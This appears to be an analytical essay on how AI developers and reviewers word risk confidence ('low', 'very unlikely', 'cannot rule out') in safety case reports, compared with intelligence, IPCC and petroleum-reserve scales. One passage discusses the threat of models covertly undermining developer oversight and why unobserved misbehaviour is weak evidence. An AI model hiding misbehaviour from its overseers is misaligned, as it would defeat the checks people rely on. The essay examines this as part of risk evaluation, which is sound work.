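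Elsewhere in the report, multiplication is the right method. Anthropic supports one of its claims that harm is "likely to be mitigated" with a chain of four steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. If each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chain has only about a 41% chance of holding. For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each step needs a probability of about 95%. A writer who calls all four steps and the conclusion "likely" has either used the word in two senses or made an arithmetic mistake, unless the steps are much more probable than "likely" suggests.

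Anthropic also describes how the claims fit together. It treats the total risk as a sum over different types of misalignment. For each type, the risk is roughly the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do, multiplied by the chance that mitigation fails. The claims supply these words:

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will mitigation work? |
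|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, in particular contexts only | Combined with expected harm | "Low" | "Likely" |

For the pervasive type, one reader might interpret "very unlikely" as a 10% chance that the misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" as a 55% chance that mitigation works, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the misalignment exists and mitigation fails. Another might choose 1% and 75%, which gives 0.25%. Both are ordinary readings of the words, yet the results differ by a factor of 18. Neither reader can calculate the expected harm, because the severity of the harm has no figure. "Low" expected harm in the other rows has the same problem. It is an amount, so it needs a unit such as deaths or dollars, which a list of probability words wouldn't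 provide.

To get the total risk, Anthropic has to add two more risks to the three types in the table: the risk from pathways it has not thought of and the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment. If "low" meant a chance of up to 1%, five "low" risks could add up to nearly 5%. Whether a total is still "low" depends on the scale's cut-offs, so a developer would have to add up the risks before choosing the word.

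The most important confidence word is the "unlikely" in Claim 1, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without anyone noticing. Much of the remaining argument relies on Anthropic not having seen certain kinds of misbehaviour, which is poor evidence if a model could hide them. Even a modest chance that Claim 1 is false could therefore account for most of the overall risk, as in the worst-case calculations by Bishop and colleagues. Anthropic seems aware of the problem, since the first limitation it lists is that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

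Even so, the August report is no worse than one with a single rating at the top. Critics can point to Claim 1, or to the chain of four steps, only because Anthropic set them out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says that he was sceptical of these reports at first but now credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to. Outsiders can put their own numbers into the structure and see which ones matter, but they can't tell from the wording of the claims which numbers Anthropic's own staff would use.

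### What it means when a reviewer agrees

METR's reviews show that a developer and a reviewer can agree on a confidence word but disagree about whether the developer's argument supports it. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with "very low" on the report's evidence alone, but it also considered later evidence.

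METR handled this difference between likelihood and strength of evidence well by giving a verdict on each. A reviewer can accept that a claim is true and still think the developer's document did little to establish it. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have left out the criticism, and "METR finds the case inadequate" might have led readers to think the models were dangerous. A standard that allowed the reviewer only one word would make one of those two mistakes hard to avoid.

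METR published an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It expected the revision to match in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording". That is sensible when confidence words have no agreed meaning. If "very low" and "low" had separate numerical ranges, replacing one with the other would change the claim, so a reviewer would have to check the exact wording too.

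METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, judged the evidence "generally clearly represented" and identified places where more analysis would help. The quoted phrase describes how well Anthropic presented its evidence. A developer could present weak evidence clearly, so the phrase shouldn't count as support for the rating itself.

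METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was, in its own words, "relatively lightweight". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) summed up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more evidence, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data, and concluded that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July "were low".

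METR endorsed a rating of "low" in both cases, once after reading a document and once after a long investigation. The lighter review states its limits in its opening paragraph, but somebody who copies the verdict into a summary can easily leave them out, and then the two ratings look equally well supported.

In the November review, METR also thought it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This does not contradict "low", because crossing a warning threshold and causing a catastrophe are different events. But "plausible" is harder to interpret. A reader can infer that the probability is too high to dismiss, but it could be 20% or 70%.

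METR gave numbers elsewhere. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are now advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of progress without AI assistance, and METR's interval includes values above and below two. The estimate describes a later date than July and a slightly different quantity, so it can't be converted directly into a probability that the July models had crossed the threshold. But it does show how uncertain METR is, which "plausible" doesn't. METR could estimate the pace of progress from data, but nobody has a comparable series of data on AI catastrophes, which may be why the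 verdict on risk was given as a word rather than a number.

Readers also cannot check most of the evidence behind that word. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When evidence is confidential, an explicit rating of its strength by someone who has seen it would be more useful than usual, because readers have no other way to judge it.

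### Words that only exclude zero

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. The phrase implies a probability above zero but sets no upper limit, so it would be true at both 2% and 90%.

Using the phrase can still be responsible. The developer is in effect admitting that an inability argument has failed, and can then strengthen its safeguards without waiting to find out whether the model has the ability. The exact probability may not matter much for that decision.

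Developers are hard to compare when they describe the same probability in different words. Suppose two companies each think there is a 20% chance that their model has crossed a dangerous threshold. One writes that this is "unlikely" and the other that it "cannot rule it out". Both statements are true, but the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning. A standard that defined "unlikely" but not "cannot rule out" would let developers choose the tone they preferred. The standard would also need to define "greater confidence", the phrase OpenAI used in its November 2026 post.

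None of the statements below includes a probability. The events and models differ from row to row, so even rows that use the same word are hard to compare.

| Source | Words | Event | Models covered | Date or period stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "Greater confidence" | Moving forward safely | None named | None |
| METR, November 2026 | "Low" | Catastrophe from automated research and development | Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
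| METR, November 2026 | "Plausible" | Crossing the early warning threshold | The same models | 15 July 2026 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Low" | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 15 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" | Reaching the Critical level for cyber capabilities | Astra | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "Very low", corrected from "low" | Alignment risk | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None |
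| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Overall risk | Mythos Preview | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Very low" | Catastrophe from automated research and development | Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" | Sabotage | Opus 4.6 | None |
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | Autonomous actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Summer 2025 |

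## Scales that tie words to probabilities, and how readers take them

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

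The board members had agreed on a phrase, so none of them noticed that they disagreed about how likely the invasion was. This was their twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier agreements had been real. The team that signs off a safety case could also agree on a phrase while its members understand it differently, even before anyone outside the team reads it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to attach odds to the words. They first gave each of eleven phrases a number, but soon dropped the list because their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and used only five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Even then, Kent's own note to readers put the chance of something that was "almost certain" not to happen at 5% or less, while his table allowed up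 to 12%.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision, and that many readers would take in only the general feel of a sentence, however carefully it was worded. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. The head of the agency could also rewrite a sentence by hand during the final review, and nobody would object if he used a word that wasn't on the list. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his associates. A survey by a CIA colleague, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement elsewhere.

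US intelligence agencies took decades to adopt a common scale. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, an experiment that a CIA article later examined for lessons. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, did not explain its confidence statements. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on how analysts express uncertainty. Those checks became part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which now includes a list of words and their percentages. The directive also requires yearly training and regular reviews of finished reports, so reviewers are responsible for catching misused words.

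### The same words on four scales

Three scales in current use can be compared with Kent's. The first is the Directive 203 scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The second is the Probability Yardstick in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The third comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out that scale's present form.

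| Term | Kent | Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" or "highly likely" | 87–99% | 80–95% | About 80–90% | 90–100% |
| "Likely" | 63–87% | 55–80% | About 55–75% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | No term for 50% | 33–66% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–40% | 20–45% | About 25–35% | 0–33% |
| "Very unlikely" or "highly unlikely" | No separate term | 5–20% | About 10–20% | 0–10% |
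| Lowest term on the scale | 2–12% | 1–5% | Above 0 to about 5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 60% probability is "likely" to an American or British intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. Differences at the low end of the scales matter more for safety claims. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" under the American Directive 203 but only "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. If AI developers had to publish a scale but could choose which one, they could make a 15% risk sound smaller by choosing the American scale, and their wording would still be correct under that scale.

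The IPCC's bands also differ from the others in that they overlap. "Likely" means at least 66%, so an author who is 97% sure of something can honestly call it "likely". Under Directive 203, the same author would have to write "almost certain". Overlapping bands suit people who can only put an upper or lower limit on a probability, as is often the case for safety engineers. A developer that knows a risk is below 10%, but not how far below, can write "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale without claiming to know more. The drawback is that a reader who sees "likely" can't tell whether the author could have used a stronger term.

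The UK yardstick, by contrast, leaves gaps between its bands. An analyst who arrives at 38% has to round up to "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%) or down to "unlikely". The term "realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's first rule, which was never to put an adjective in front of "possibility". He wanted to keep "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

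A scale covers only the words on it, so the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) asks British analysts, in its professional standards, to explain any other probability language they use. A similar rule would have applied to OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out".

Neither intelligence scale gives "high confidence" a probability. In Directive 203, confidence refers to the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. Analysts can therefore judge an event "unlikely" with either high or low confidence.

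### How the IPCC defined "high confidence" and then stopped

The IPCC did once attach a number to "high confidence". IPCC (2005) guidance for the authors of its 2007 assessment defined five levels by their chance of being correct:

- very high confidence: at least 9 out of 10
- high confidence: about 8 out of 10
- medium confidence: about 5 out of 10
- low confidence: about 2 out of 10
- very low confidence: less than 1 out of 10

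Authors could use these confidence levels for expert judgements about whether a model, an analysis or a statement was correct. They had a separate likelihood scale for well-defined outcomes, on which "likely" already meant more than 66%. A third set of terms, without numbers, described how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed on it. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* shows that the volume on climate impacts printed the confidence levels for its readers.

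The IPCC used to define five confidence phrases with numbers, which is almost exactly what a shared definition for AI safety case reports would do. In November 2010 it kept the phrases and removed the numbers, and Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

One reason was that the IPCC's three working groups had used the scales in three different ways, according to its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). The group on physical science mostly used likelihood. The group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only the terms for evidence and agreement. In July 2010 the groups' leaders met at Stanford and decided to write new guidance that all three could follow.

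The following month the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, published an independent review of the IPCC. The reviewers found that authors had given "high confidence" to claims with very little evidence. One such claim, that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020, rested on a small number of unpublished studies. By the official definition, "high confidence" meant that the claim had about an 80% chance of being correct.

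The reviewers also found claims too vague to have a probability. The impacts report gave "high confidence" to a statement that heatwaves would increase health risks in Central and Eastern Europe, but it did not say when, or under how much warming. Almost any future would fit that statement, so it is hard to say what an 80% chance of being correct would mean. The African claim is vague in the same way, because a fall of 5% is also a fall of "up to" 50%. The 2005 guidance had warned authors against trivialising their statements to increase their confidence. The reviewers feared that if authors kept giving confidence levels to imprecise claims, they would write claims nobody could refute, and "very high confidence" would mean very little.

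They also doubted that a second numerical scale added anything. For example, someone could say they have very high confidence that a roll of two dice is extremely unlikely to produce two sixes, but it is simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely.

These objections concerned how authors had used "about 8 out of 10", not how readers had understood it. The reviewers also recommended that the IPCC print probabilities beside its likelihood words. The IPCC kept giving numbers to outcomes that somebody could check, and stopped only for judgements about evidence.

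Under the 2010 guidance, authors work roughly as follows:

1. They grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They grade the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two grades into a level of confidence. There is no formula, so two teams with the same grades could choose different levels.
4. If confidence is high or very high, and the outcome is well defined, they can add a likelihood or a full range of figures.

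Authors must also explain in the chapter how they reached each grade. If a finding has a likelihood but no confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is at least high.

The 2010 guidance could be applied to the claim in the cyber example that a developer could take its model offline within seven days. The evidence was one successful test of the emergency protocol, so an author would probably grade it "limited". If the reviewers also disputed whether staff would follow the protocol under pressure, agreement would be low. The guidance would then let the author report only "limited evidence, low agreement". A standard that only defined "high confidence" as 90% would not have stopped the author from using that phrase.

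The change left levels of confidence without numbers, so nobody can check them against outcomes, and it gave the same phrase different meanings in successive reports. It also did not end the confusion. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* complained that readers now faced yet another scale on top of evidence and agreement. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that authors applied the new framework inconsistently in the next assessment and that the differences between its three scales remain unclear. The IPCC had more than twenty years of practice with this kind of formal guidance when Janzwood wrote, whereas AI developers would be starting with none.

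### Whether readers adopt the published meaning

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) used sentences from the 2007 climate assessment to test whether readers adopt the IPCC's definitions of probability terms. The 223 volunteers (Fordham University's figure) each judged 13 sentences and assigned a number to each probability term. Their numbers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even among those who had the definitions available.

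The volunteers usually took the terms to be less extreme than the authors had intended. A larger project extended the work to 24 countries, and Budescu (2016) reports that every sample showed the same pattern, with readings much closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Readers put "very likely" below the official 90% and "very unlikely" above the official 10%.

Some of this pull towards the middle would occur even if readers made only random mistakes. "Virtually certain" means 99% or more, so anyone who misreads it by more than a percentage point must guess too low. But random mistakes don't explain everything, because "likely" starts at 66%, which leaves plenty of room to guess higher. Readers' doubts about climate science might also have lowered their answers. The researchers tried to separate meaning from belief by asking readers for the lowest and highest probability that each sentence was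 intended to convey, as well as a best estimate.

The 24-country project also tested a remedy by randomly assigning people to one of two groups. One group read the sentences as the IPCC had printed them and could look at the table of definitions. The other group saw the range inside the sentence every time, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)" in a heatwave forecast. Budescu describes the second format as highly beneficial, and Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, says the numbers "considerably improved communication" for most people around the world.

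Both groups had access to the same definitions, so the gain came from where the numbers were placed. A standard that consists of a glossary, whether at the back of a safety case report or on a standards body's website, resembles the condition in which readers did worse. A board member reading a two-page summary might never see the glossary.

The test is fairly easy when the sentence includes numbers, because someone who has just read "greater than 90%" can more or less copy the figure when asked to estimate a probability. Still, in a safety report that would be enough to tell readers what the writer meant. The test sentences were also about the climate, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release may read more carefully or more suspiciously than a volunteer.

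Another remedy is to choose definitions that fit how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, worked out which range for each phrase would produce the most agreement between writers and readers. Their list was more effective than the IPCC's. The UK yardstick's designers likewise used academic research to match its bands as closely as they could to an average reader's understanding. If an AI committee defined "high confidence" as 99.9% because the stakes are high, readers would have to set aside what they normally mean by the phrase, and the experiments suggest that many wouldn't.

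Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so even with a well-chosen band, "unlikely" might not mean the same for a server outage as for a mass-casualty attack. They also recommend stating both sides of a risk, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. A developer that writes "90% confident that the safeguards will hold" could add "a 10% chance that they will not".

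The British government prefers words to numbers in intelligence reports because a figure such as 55% might look more precise than the evidence allows. This is a good argument against printing a single figure such as "63%", but a weaker one against printing the range, since "likely (55–75%)" is no more precise than "likely" to a reader who knows the yardstick. Under the IPCC guidance, by contrast, a range of figures is preferable to the guidance's own terms when authors have enough information to give one.

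### Risks below one per cent

Most of these scales have few or no terms for small probabilities, and most catastrophic risks have small probabilities. The lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. In an illustrative AI safety objective, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at one in ten million per year. A risk of 1% is 100,000 times larger, but both would be "exceptionally unlikely". The UK's "remote chance" goes up to 5%, and Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1%.

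The IPCC could add a word for each further factor of ten, but going from 1% down to one in ten million would take five more words. That would bring the scale from seven terms to twelve, one more than were on the list Kent and Foster abandoned. It would also be hard to find five phrases that an ordinary reader would put in the right order.

Medicine has a scale for lower probabilities. Official European terms for side effects call a reaction "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, "uncommon" down to 1 in 1,000, "rare" down to 1 in 10,000, and "very rare" below that. Patients tend to read these words as much larger risks than the definitions allow, because the words suggest higher frequencies in ordinary use. Few people, for example, would call a reaction "common" if it affected only 2 patients in 100. This misreading makes patients more cautious about side effects, but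 it can also put them off a medicine they need.

An AI developer might face the reverse problem. If it described a one-in-a-million risk as "very rare" and readers took this to mean 1 in 50, the report would alarm them needlessly, and the developer would have good reason to go back to vaguer, more soothing words.

Officials who plan for national emergencies mostly avoid the problem by using figures. A planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) includes a hazard in the country's risk assessment only if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) sets the threshold at about 1 in 100,000 in the next year. The two thresholds are equivalent if the risk is spread evenly over the five years. Readers can check this with simple arithmetic, but they couldn't if one document had said "remote" and the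 other "very rare".

Deliberate attacks are the closest match to AI misuse, but they are harder to assign probabilities to than hazards. The same document sets a numerical threshold for hazards, but includes a threat if there is credible intelligence that somebody has both the intent and the ability to carry it out. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials use the intelligence yardstick to score malicious risks, weighing intent, capability and the target's vulnerability. This produces a percentage that they can plot beside the risk of floods. But the yardstick, at least in its 2025 form, has only one term, "remote chance", for any attack with a probability below about 5%.

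### Borrowing the climate scale for AI

A participant in an online forum proposed that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially in position papers and other writing for the public. The participant argued that AI safety, like climate science, is a controversial field in which many people are confused in good faith about how likely experts think something is. The IPCC list is well known, and authors have used and refined it for about thirty years under hostile scrutiny. The proposal covered only the likelihood terms and left out "high confidence", the phrase that AI developers would most like to use and the one that the IPCC could not successfully tie to a number.

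The proposer raised the main objection in the same post, which is that AI researchers sometimes need to discuss much more extreme probabilities than climate scientists do. If "virtually certain" starts at 99%, there is no separate word for 99.99%. The proposer tentatively answered that such extreme estimates should probably be given as numbers anyway.

Others questioned the choice of scale, and one commenter suggested the UK yardstick, which has less detail at the extremes but whose bands do not overlap. The proposer preferred overlapping bands for discussing risk, arguing that a researcher is more likely to want to say "at least 66%" than "between 56% and 70%". That seems right for stating a limit on a risk, but overlapping bands are less useful for comparing two developers, because "unlikely" on the IPCC scale could mean 30% from one and 2% from the other.

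Another commenter proposed dropping the shared table and printing the probability in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)". Writers could then choose any phrase that suited the sentence, and readers would not need to know a convention. The table's proposer agreed that this was often better, and said the standard terms were for cases where a writer would otherwise use words alone.

Putting the number in brackets after the word also did better in Budescu's experiments, although the number there was a range from the official scale, not the writer's own estimate. The format works for risks of any size, since "very unlikely (below 1 in 50,000 a year)" needs no new vocabulary. It makes the choice of scale matter much less, because a developer that calls a 15% risk "very unlikely" has to print the 15% next to it.

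## How petroleum reporting ties confidence to a 90% probability

An oil company's most valuable asset is usually underground and can't be counted directly, so investors rely on the company's own engineers to estimate how much oil it will eventually sell. If one company counts only the oil it is nearly sure of and another counts everything it hopes to find, their totals can't be meaningfully compared. To solve this, the industry defined "proved" reserves as a quantity that the company has at least a 90% probability of recovering. This is probably the closest existing parallel to assigning a number to "high confidence".

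The petroleum industry took decades to agree on common definitions. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (PRMS, 2018), a widely used international standard, efforts to define petroleum resources began in the 1930s, and early guidance focused on proved reserves. The Society and the World Petroleum Congress published separate but very similar definitions in 1987, then replaced them with a joint set in 1997. Seven professional bodies now sponsor the PRMS, and regulators in many countries refer to it.

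### Whether a project goes ahead, and how much it yields

The PRMS separates the chance that the company will develop the oil at all, called the chance of commerciality, from the uncertainty about how much oil the project will produce if it goes ahead. The standard's main chart plots the chance of commerciality on the vertical axis and the range of quantities on the horizontal axis.

Undiscovered oil is classed as a "prospective resource", low on the vertical axis. Its chance of commerciality is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of developing it once found, so a 30% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of development give 15%. Oil that a company has found but can't yet justify developing is a "contingent resource". It becomes "reserves" only when the company firmly intends to develop it and has evidence about finance, buyers, transport and permits, normally with work due to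 start within five years. The PRMS also requires "a high degree of certainty" that the project will go ahead, but does not give a percentage.

The percentages belong to the horizontal axis. When engineers use probabilities, they give three estimates of the quantity:

- P90, the low estimate: there is at least a 90% probability of recovering this much or more.
- P50, the best estimate: there is at least a 50% probability of recovering this much or more.
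- P10, the high estimate: there is at least a 10% probability of recovering this much or more.

The notation is easy to read backwards, because P90 is the smallest of the three quantities. Proved reserves are the P90 quantity. Probable reserves are the extra oil between the low and best estimates, and possible reserves are the extra between the best and high estimates. Suppose a field's recoverable oil follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 million barrels and a standard deviation of 20 million. Its reserves, in millions of barrels, would be:

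| Category | Amount in this category | Running total | Probability of recovering at least the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 74 | 74 | 90% |
| Probable | 26 | 100 | 50% |
| Possible | 26 | 126 | 10% |

Petroleum reporting fixes the probability and lets the quantity vary. Every company reports the amount of oil it is 90% sure it can recover, so a company with poor data has to report less. AI developers mostly choose a claim first, such as "no unacceptable cyber risk", and then find a confidence word for it. A developer using the petroleum method would instead report the failure rate it was 90% sure of staying below, and weaker evidence would lead to a higher reported rate.

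### Two routes to "reasonable certainty"

American law has its own phrase for the same standard. Under Rule 4-10 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, proved reserves are quantities that engineers can estimate with "reasonable certainty" to be economically producible. The current text, in eCFR's *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, gives the phrase a different meaning for each of two methods:

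- In a deterministic estimate, the engineer picks a single value for each input, such as the area of the reservoir, its thickness and the share of the oil that wells can bring up. Reasonable certainty then means "a high degree of confidence that the quantities will be recovered".
- In a probabilistic estimate, the engineer gives each input a range of values and generates a full range of outcomes from them, usually by having a computer try thousands of combinations. Reasonable certainty then means "at least a 90% probability" of recovering the estimate or more.

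So a company can still satisfy the rule with a confidence word. The percentage is also fairly recent. The SEC amended the rule in January 2009, and the older definition, which it quoted in a 2004 order against the oil company Shell, used "reasonable certainty" without a percentage.

The PRMS states that the two methods should give comparable results and that an engineer should be ready to explain any material difference. But it also says that deterministic estimates "do not have associated quantitatively defined probabilities", which makes agreement hard to check.

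A deterministic estimate described as highly confident can have a probability well above or below 90%. Suppose the recoverable oil is the product of three independent inputs, each with the same lognormal spread. A cautious engineer picks a value for each input that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding, and multiplies the three. The chance of recovering at least that much oil is nearly 99%, because all three inputs are unlikely to be so low at once. If another engineer uses the median of each input instead, the chance is 50%. Both engineers could describe themselves as highly confident, and those words don't specify where between 50% and 99% a deterministic estimate should fall.

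Under the SEC's definition, a high degree of confidence exists only if the quantity is "much more likely to be achieved than not", and if later data are much more likely to raise the estimate of the field's total recovery, or leave it unchanged, than to lower it. A 75% probability could still meet the first condition. The second is more useful because an outsider can check it. In the example field, the proved figure is 74 million barrels and the average outcome is 100 million, so new information should raise the proved figure most of the time. If a company keeps having to lower its proved estimates, investors can tell, without waiting for the field to run dry, that it isn't reporting a P90.

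Rules about evidence also limit what an engineer can claim under either method. If there is no data on where the oil ends and the water begins, engineers can count proved reserves only down to the lowest oil that a well has found, unless other reliable evidence establishes a deeper limit. Under the PRMS, engineers may have to constrain a probabilistic calculation so that its results stay within the deterministic guidelines. The number therefore depends on many detailed rules, but SEC staff once wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to write reserve definitions that easily cover every situation.

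### Why ten 90% estimates don't add up to a 90% total

Companies also report totals for countries, continents and the whole business. The obvious way to get a total is to add up the proved reserves of each field, but the sum no longer has a 90% probability. Take ten fields like the one in the table, and assume that they are independent:

1. Each field has a P90 of 100 − 1.28 × 20, or about 74.4 million barrels. Ten of these add up to 744 million.
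2. The total for all ten fields has a mean of 1,000 million. For independent fields the variances add, so its standard deviation is √10 × 20, or about 63 million.
3. The P90 of the total is therefore 1,000 − 1.28 × 63, or about 919 million.

The total would come in below 744 million only if nearly all the fields fell short of expectations at once. The probability of that is about 1 in 40,000, so the company's "90%" figure is closer to 99.997%. The Society of Petroleum Engineers calls this the portfolio effect. It works in reverse for the high estimates, which add up to 1,256 million when the true P10 of the total is about 1,081 million. Sub-claims in a safety case have the opposite problem to proved reserves, because a conclusion that needs all of them to be true is less certain than any one of them.

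The effect makes companies' proved reserves hard to compare. Suppose a second company has one large field with a mean of 1,000 million barrels and a standard deviation of 200 million. Its P90 is also 744 million. Both companies would report the same proved reserves under the same definition, but the company with one field has a 1 in 10 chance of falling short of that figure, while the company with ten fields has almost none.

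Statistical aggregation gives 919 million if the fields are independent, but often they are not. If the ten fields have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same geologists made the same assumptions about all of them, the true P90 of the total is about 810 million, and a company that reported 919 million would have only about a 71% chance of reaching it. The PRMS recommends simple addition for reporting anything larger than a field, property or project, and warns that the proved total may be very conservative. That is a sensible choice for investors worried about exaggeration, but it means that the totals most of them look at no longer correspond to a 90% probability.

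### Shell's missing barrels

On 9 January 2004 Shell revealed that it had overstated its proved reserves. By 24 May, after several more announcements, it had removed 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that combines oil and gas), or about 23% of the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) puts the overstatement at between 16% and 25% in every year from 1997 to 2002. On the day of the first announcement, shares in Shell's British parent company fell by 7.5%, cutting its market value by about £2.9 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004).

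Investors had been watching Shell's reserves replacement ratio, which is the proved reserves a company adds in a period divided by the amount it produces. Shell had reported a ratio of 100% for 1998 to 2002, but the corrected figure was about 80%. For 1999 alone, the correction lowered the ratio from 56% to −5%, which means Shell's proved reserves would have shrunk that year even if it had produced nothing.

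The SEC blamed Shell's desire to make its ratio look strong, internal guidelines that did not follow Rule 4-10, and weak controls. One change to the guidelines exploited the difference between the two estimation methods. In 1997, after its ratio had lagged behind competitors' for several years, Shell set up a team partly to find out whether it was reporting too cautiously. The team considered switching every field to the deterministic estimates that American competitors used, but found that this might not raise the total much. From 1998 Shell kept its probabilistic method for younger fields but used a more deterministic one for "mature" fields, where it told its local units to raise proved reserves to the "expectation" volume, roughly the best estimate.

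In the example field, that would raise proved reserves from 74 to 100 million barrels without a new well. The change accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves that Shell added in 1998, and for more than 1.2 billion barrels by 2001. Shell's only public explanation was one sentence saying that estimation methods "have been refined during 1998".

This can be reasonable in old fields, where the low and best estimates can be almost the same after years of steady production. The PRMS now allows engineers to use the best estimate for both when that happens. But Shell generally treated a field as mature once it had produced more than 30% of its expectation volume, when a lot of uncertainty could remain. The SEC also found that some local units, particularly in Nigeria, had not done the analysis needed to support the increase.

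A 90% definition might have made that change harder to defend, but it would have done little to stop Shell overstating its proved reserves at Gorgon, a gas field off north-western Australia. Shell recorded more than 550 million barrels there in 1997 with no contract to sell the gas, no firm development plan and no final decision to invest. It later learned that none of its partners had recorded any proved reserves in the field. The main doubt was whether the project would go ahead, so Shell's staff could have been 99% sure of the amount of gas and still have been wrong to call it proved. That kind of doubt belongs on the vertical axis, for which even the modern standard sets no percentage.

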